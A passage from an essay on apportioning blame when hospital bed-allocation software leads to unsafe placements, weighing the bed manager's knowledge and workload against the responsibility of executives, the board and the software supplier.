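The English safety standards place duties on organisations and do not define when a bed manager is personally to blame. In England, a patient harmed by a careless placement would normally claim against the hospital trust, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The trust could still discipline the bed manager.

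It is fair to blame the person who allocated a bed only if she could have known about the problem, had time to act and had the authority to do something better. Suppose a safe bed is free, the screen clearly marks another bed as a breach, and on a quiet afternoon she chooses the marked bed without asking anybody. She should answer for that, but the hospital should also explain why the software let her do it without anyone authorising it.

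On a busy night, the reviewer's approval may be little more than a formality. If she receives 100 suggestions in an eight-hour shift and each takes five minutes to check, she would need 8 hours 20 minutes to check them all. A hospital that relies on her as its safeguard has to give her enough time or reduce the number of suggestions she needs to check. Otherwise, she is blamed for someone else's staffing decision.

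One objection is that excusing her would make the final check even weaker, since people may take less care if they won't be held responsible. Even when no bed is safe, she can usually still report the shortage, ask for help in time and record what she knew. It is reasonable to hold her to those duties, while the executive answers for accepting a breach and the board for how often the hospital runs out of safe beds. The supplier should answer for software that hides a warning or misapplies a rule.

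Responsibility is harder to assign in the influenza patient's case. Somebody had to request the closed room by 17:20, and the bed manager did not request it at 17:10. If the screen displayed the deadline and she ignored it, she bears some responsibility. If she had to work out the deadline herself while dealing with six other patients, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the process. To find out which happened, an investigator needs a copy of the screen at 17:10 and a count of the other cases she had open.
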